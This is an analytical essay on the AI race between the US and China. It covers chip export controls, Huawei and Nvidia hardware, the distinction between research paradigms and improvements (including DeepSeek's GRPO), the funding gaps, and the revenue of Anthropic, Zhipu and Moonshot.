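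Training a model is harder than serving it. A large training run may use thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in one chip can stop the whole run. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also build up, so engineers have to work out whether a bad result comes from their idea, their program or the hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but switched back to Nvidia's after persistent failures, and kept Huawei's for serving.

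Zhipu can't legally buy Nvidia's advanced chips. Four days after the summit it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware and software. This shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive model without Nvidia, but GLM-Image has only about 16 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. The evidence still suggests that the largest Chinese models are trained on Nvidia chips. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers mostly used Blackwell chips through partners abroad, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on Blackwell chips.

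### The case for controls

Anthropic is among the strongest supporters of the controls. At Davos, ten days after the summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chairman John Moolenaar also supported the controls, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead.

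The argument is strongest when it starts from what China can't replace. Methods spread through papers, employees and published models, and distillation spreads some of what a model can do, but chips can't be copied in these ways. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's compute rather than replacing a Huawei chip. That extra compute may matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a company could then turn compute directly into better models. Beijing has also wanted its own chip industry for years, so American sales would not persuade it to give up on building one.

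Chris McGuire, a former US official, also made a military argument, telling Reuters that more than 30% of the chips had gone to companies that the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military. The committee named four such companies, which received 31% of the approvals, but how many chips reached them is unknown.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits this case. Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than they could get, and Beijing relaxed its own limits on them in July even though it preferred Chinese chips. Beijing had also restricted the chips when sales were legal, which weakens the claim that selling them would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

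However, the controls have not visibly widened the gap between American and Chinese models. On Epoch's index, Chinese models took about seven months to match American records both before and during 2026. The lag could plausibly have been shorter without the controls, but smuggled and rented chips make it very hard to estimate by how much.

### The case for selling

Huang argued for years that the controls harmed the United States. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". When the department permitted H200 sales, Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

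The more serious version of this argument is that the controls also give Huawei customers. Chinese companies would normally avoid a Huawei chip with worse software. If they can't buy Nvidia's, they have to use Huawei's, report its faults and write the missing programs, and their purchases give Huawei the money to design a better chip. After some years, China could have an industry that no longer needs American chips and can sell its own abroad. The United States would then have lost both the sales and its ability to restrict China's supply of chips.

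The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year, or 10–14% of its current annual rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected orders for newer chips to keep overall revenue from falling. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes to other customers, losing China would cost it much less than Jefferies estimated.

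GLM-Image and the work on CANN support the claim that restrictions push Chinese companies to make domestic chips usable. But Beijing was also pushing them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. American controls and Beijing's policy have both increased Huawei's orders, so it is hard to tell how much of Huawei's progress each has caused.

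The two sides could both be right at different times. Suppose Huawei makes the equivalent of 480,000 H200s in 2026. Suppose also that its output doubles every year if there are no American sales to China, but grows by only 70% a year if Nvidia sells China 900,000 H200s a year.

| Year | China's new chips without sales (millions) | China's new chips with sales (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
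| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2029 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 2030 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In this example, the ban leaves China with fewer new chips each year until 2029 and fewer chips in total until 2030. The growth rates are invented, and if memory supply limits Huawei, its output may not double even once. But the example shows that the two sides would have to settle how much faster Huawei grows because of the controls. It also shows why people who expect the race to be decided in the next few years would favour controls, while those who expect it to last decades might not.

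## Whether China can open a new line of research and pay for it

Yao thought China needed other things besides better chips, above all researchers who will bet on unproven ideas and business customers who will pay for the best model. Since 2024 Chinese labs have produced many improvements that others now use, but no new paradigm. In 2026 they could raise money much more easily and their sales grew very fast, but Anthropic's revenue is still about 50 times Zhipu's.

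### Telling an improvement from a new direction

The speakers used "paradigm" loosely. On a strict definition, a new paradigm gives developers a new way to turn compute into ability, and it keeps working as they add more compute. An improvement lets them reach the same ability with less compute. A method is an improvement if a laboratory that didn't know it could match the result just by using ten times as much compute.

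Muon is only an improvement by this test, because a developer with twice the compute could match it using the older optimiser. Reasoning models count as a new paradigm. Researchers believe OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to pretrain GPT-4.5 as to pretrain GPT-4. But GPT-4.5 solved only 37% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a much smaller model trained to reason, solved 87%.

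The table lists some of the most widely adopted methods since 2024.

| Method | Where it began | Some later users | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning (o1, 2024) | OpenAI | Nearly every leading developer | New paradigm |
| Muon (2024) | Keller Jordan and colleagues, United States | Moonshot, Essential AI | Improvement |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | MIT and Nvidia | Alibaba, Moonshot | Improvement |
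| Coding agents run from the command line (Claude Code, 2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot | New kind of product |
| Group relative policy optimisation (2024) | DeepSeek | Alibaba, Nvidia, Allen Institute for AI | Improvement |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | DeepSeek | Moonshot, the French company Mistral | Improvement |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (2025) | DeepSeek | Zhipu, Moonshot | Improvement |
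| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | Moonshot | Zhipu | Improvement |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is probably the most influential of the Chinese methods. In reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether an answer was better than the model usually manages on that problem. The standard method trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the usual reward. DeepSeek instead had the model answer each problem several times and compared each reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

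$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about –0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The developer no longer needs the second model, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

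DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, and later used it to train R1. This is the best case for counting a Chinese laboratory among the founders of the reasoning paradigm. OpenAI had kept its method secret, so most of the world learned how to train reasoning models from the version DeepSeek worked out and published. But by then o1 had already shown that the approach was worth a large investment. Yao thought too few people in China would take the risk of investing before that had been shown.

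On the strict definition, the Chinese contributions are all improvements, but the table contains only one new paradigm. Even if Chinese laboratories had a one-in-three chance of opening each new paradigm, an American laboratory would be twice as likely to open the first. The record therefore fits Yao's worry but is weak evidence about what happens next.

China looks stronger in academic research. Stanford's index, as reported by Caixin Global, found that China produced 41% of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33% in 2021. China also holds most of the world's AI patents, though CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) notes that American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. These counts miss much of the most valuable American work, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models. Still, they suggest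 that China has plenty of people capable of original research, so it may instead lack laboratories that let them try it at scale.

### What the investment figures leave out

Lin had blamed cautious wealthy people for part of China's disadvantage. The usual evidence for this is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The ratio is larger for generative AI, which produces text, images and video, at $163.6 billion to $1.5 billion. One OpenAI funding round raised $40 billion, more than three times China's total for all AI.

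The figures cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They don't include what large companies spend on their own models, which matters for both countries but particularly for China, where Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance do much of the AI development. They would also miss almost all of DeepSeek's early funding, because it began as a side project at a hedge fund.

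The other large omission is state money. Chinese governments set up "guidance funds", which invest in companies to earn a return and advance official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is about $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's private total for 2025 would reduce the ratio from 23 to about 14. If the funds invested all of it in the last ten of those years, the yearly figure would be $18 billion and the ratio about nine. The United States spends public money too, but Stanford HAI counts only about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024.

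The funding gap between the two countries looks much smaller over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757 billion into American AI companies and $132 billion into Chinese ones. If the whole $184 billion is added to the Chinese side, the American total is 2.4 times the Chinese one, though the periods don't quite match and some deals may appear in both Chinese figures. The American lead in funding is fairly new, since 38% of the American total for those 13 years came in 2025.

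State funds may not support the kind of research Yao wanted, since an official who loses public money on a strange idea will have to explain it. The number of companies funded may matter as much as the total amount invested. In 2025 investors backed 1,953 new AI companies in the United States and 161 in China. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an important new approach, the chance of at least one success would be 86% in the United States and 15% in China. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and most of these companies only build applications, but a country that funds twelve times as many companies should expect to find more new approaches.

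Chinese investors became much bolder in 2026. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) reported that Moonshot was raising money in June at six times its valuation of half a year earlier. By September it was seeking a $50 billion valuation. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026) reported that Zhipu sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in July. In September Zhipu announced plans to raise another $5 billion. Zhipu's two deals together equal almost three-quarters of China's private AI investment in 2025, but Stanford's measure would leave them out because Zhipu is now listed.

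The investors took real risks. Zhipu's shares began trading at HK$116.20 in January, reached HK$2,980 in June and had fallen to HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Anyone who bought at July's price of HK$1,588 had lost more than half their money by then. This risk-taking doesn't fit well with Lin's remark that wealthy people in China prefer safe things. But these investors were backing companies whose coding models already sold, while Yao was worried about ideas that nobody has shown to work.

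### Researchers and the pressure to ship

The United States is attracting fewer AI researchers than it did. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone. These figures imply that the number was still a little over half its 2017 level in 2024, so about half of the decline came in 2025. They cover people from every country and don't show that those people went to China instead.

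Most Chinese researchers already in the United States seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. Seven of the first 11 people Meta named to its superintelligence team that year were born in China. A few important people have left for China, including Yao, and by July a second former OpenAI researcher had joined him at Tencent. Even a few such moves may matter, because someone who has worked at OpenAI knows which of its experiments failed.

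One Chinese founder also reports less doubt about talent at home. Wang Qian, who runs a robotics company, said on television in January that people used to ask him whether he should start it in the United States, but that "no one asks those questions anymore" (translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*). This is weak evidence because he was appearing with Alibaba Cloud executives on a programme that celebrated Chinese models, though he did acknowledge a remaining gap in computing power and semiconductors.

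These researchers work under heavy pressure to release models quickly. Tang told the panel that developers compete on speed and timing, and that when a bet fails, "half a year may just be gone", in ChinaTalk's translation. Zhipu has released a new flagship about every two months, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026). A team on that schedule can't easily spend a year on continual learning research that may produce nothing.

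Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan (about $317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, 2.2 times its revenue. Part of this went into GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 but had more reinforcement learning on long tasks. Zhipu says this raised the share of coding tasks the model finishes by more than 50%. The method was already known to work, and a company could hardly be expected to give up such an excellent result for something less certain. American developers are also tempted to favor proven methods, but OpenAI has enough compute to pursue less certain research as well.

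### The ten tasks

Yao's example of the employee with ten daily tasks explains why business customers could pay for riskier research. A very good model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one gets five or six (nine and five in Geopolitechs' translation), and someone has to find the mistakes.

Suppose the employee, who earns $200,000 a year, works 250 days, which makes each task worth $80. If the model gets $s$ tasks right and checking an answer takes a fraction $c$ of the time needed to do the task, the model saves this much a day:

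$$\text{saving} = 80\,(s - 10c)$$

This assumes that the employee checks all ten answers and redoes every wrong one from scratch. The table uses the midpoints of Yao's ranges.

| Time to check an answer, as a share of the task | Saving with 8.5 correct | Saving with 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | $680 | $440 |
| 20% | $520 | $280 |
| 50% | $280 | $40 |

In every row, the better model is worth $240 a day more than the weaker one, or about $5,000 a month. At Yao's prices, it costs at most $180 a month more. When checking takes half as long as doing the work, the weaker model is worth almost nothing, even though it gets nearly two-thirds as many tasks right.

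Automatic checking is one of two changes that would weaken the argument. Software engineers often have it because they can run tests, which let them try a model several times and keep an answer that passes. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 55% of the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 91% of the time. If it costs a fifth as much as the best model, those three attempts cost 60% as much as one attempt by the best model. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model often repeats the same mistake when it retries a task.

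The way customers pay has also changed. Yao was comparing monthly subscriptions, but companies now pay by the token for much of their agents' work. If a company's staff each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, $2,400 worth a day, it could save $1,920 per person per day by switching to a model at a fifth of the price. That is far more than the $240 in the example, although work on that scale also contains more mistakes to find. Osmonbekov cites a McKinsey survey in which 20% of business leaders said that costs such as tokens were limiting their use of AI.

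A company could also send easy work to a cheap model and the rest to the best model. If the cheap model can handle three-quarters of the tasks at a fifth of the price, the bill falls by 60%. But the company has to know in advance which tasks are easy, and the employee in Yao's example doesn't know that.

### Who business customers pay

Revenue so far strongly supports Yao. AI companies usually report annual recurring revenue or a run rate, which estimates a year's sales from recent ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes Anthropic's figure from a filing with the US financial regulator. The Chinese figures come from Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on what Moonshot told investors.

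| Company | Annualised revenue | Date | Target for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 31 October | None given |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | August | $3 billion |
| Moonshot | Just over $1 billion | August | $2 billion |

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That increase is twice the combined run rate that Zhipu and Moonshot hope to reach by the end of the year. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, which amounts to at least $1.19 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). That is more than private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

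Not all of that revenue is available for research. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reported growing losses, while Dina described the company as profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. But revenue on this scale has helped Anthropic commit to $451.6 billion of purchases and leases by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing. This is the advantage Yao described, in which the company with the best model earns the money to build the next one.

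The Chinese companies are growing faster from a much lower base. Zhipu's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, while the same growth took Anthropic 15 months. Moonshot's more than tripled between June and August, after the release of K3. Both Chinese companies now depend heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. APIs and the related platform brought in 86.5% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of the year. The API share at Moonshot has reached 70%, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026).

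Alibaba is harder to compare because it sells Qwen as part of a much larger cloud business. In January its cloud division's technology chief said Qwen had served more than a million enterprise customers, and the television host put its share of China's large-model market at over a third. Many of those customers probably pay little compared with Anthropic's, since Alibaba aims some of its services at small manufacturers of toys and headphones.

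Some of the revenue gap comes from the shortage of chips. Li (2026) reports in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that Zhipu raised its year-end target by 25% in September, after new financing eased a compute shortage that had limited its growth. So at least one Chinese company had customers it couldn't serve. A company that lacks chips also loses the sales that would pay for more of them, so chips and business demand are linked, though Yao had treated them as separate conditions.

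His alternative plan for Tencent was to start with its own staff. A company of 100,000 people has plenty of work for a coding agent, and its engineers' daily work produces realistic training data that a start-up would have to buy from a few specialist suppliers. This would help Tencent improve its models without waiting for Chinese businesses to start paying. It wouldn't bring in new revenue, but Tencent has other sources of income.

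### Cheaper models abroad

Chinese developers have found many of their customers overseas, as Yao said they would have to. In June Moonshot's head of enterprise business said that paying users abroad had risen 400% and that the company sold its products in more than 200 countries and regions (李, 2026, *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*). In August Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking 30% of their revenue from hosting its models. K3's licence requires any company that earns more than $20 million in 12 months from hosting the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so an open-weight model can still bring in money from its largest commercial users.

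Qwen's reach looks much wider when measured by downloads. By January, users had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times and built about 180,000 other models from them. Wang's robotics company chose Qwen because it needed to change the model's inner workings, which it couldn't do with a closed one. The chairman of Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, also liked being able to run the model on his company's own machines. Cost was another reason for choosing Qwen.

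Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models, suggests the same. Gul (2026) notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. Token share there is a good measure of what price-conscious developers choose but not of the whole market, because a nearly free token counts the same as an expensive one and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

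Zhipu raised its API prices by about 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use still grew by about 400%. Its overseas subscriptions now cost nearly as much as Claude Code. The gross margin on its API business was about 25% in the first half of the year, up from roughly zero in the same period of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). As Yao's argument predicts, customers paid more as GLM improved, and they paid it to a Chinese company that didn't have the best model in the world.

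Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, while models that can do new kinds of work stay expensive. Zhipu sells both kinds of model, since GLM-5.3-Flash costs about a tenth as much as GLM-5.2. If he is right, a Chinese company can build a good business on last year's abilities, but most of the profit will go to whichever company is first to do something new.

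### Many strong developers

Gul argues that looking for one Chinese company to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic may be a mistake. He sees three companies competing at the American frontier, while in China dozens build competitive models and different ones lead in different areas. ByteDance, for instance, has one of the world's best video generators. If one or two Chinese companies fail, the others can continue.

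The food-delivery company Meituan released its LongCat 2.0 model in June, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. According to Gul, Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, which makes it a much stronger example than Zhipu's image generator of what a company can do without Nvidia. Meituan and DeepSeek's parent both had profitable businesses that could pay for an experiment in AI, a kind of risk-taking that venture capital figures don't include.

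Whether many developers are better than one at finding new methods depends on how much they copy each other. Suppose a country can afford to test 100 ideas, each with a 4% chance of leading to an important improvement. The chance of finding at least one improvement is 98%, whether one laboratory tests all the ideas or ten laboratories test ten different ideas each. But if all ten laboratories choose the same ten ideas, the chance falls to 34%. Yao's complaint that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems is more serious in a country with many developers, because they are likely to agree on which problems are safe.

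Publishing reduces this duplication, but each laboratory still has to pay for its own large training runs and do them on its share of a limited national supply of chips. A single company with all ten laboratories' chips might be able to pursue an idea that works only at a very large scale, even if none of the ten could do so alone.

Gul's argument also addresses a different question from Li's, which was about one company in first place. A dozen good developers facing the same chip shortage might all finish behind the same American rival, but they would still make it hard for that rival to charge high prices for anything except its newest model.
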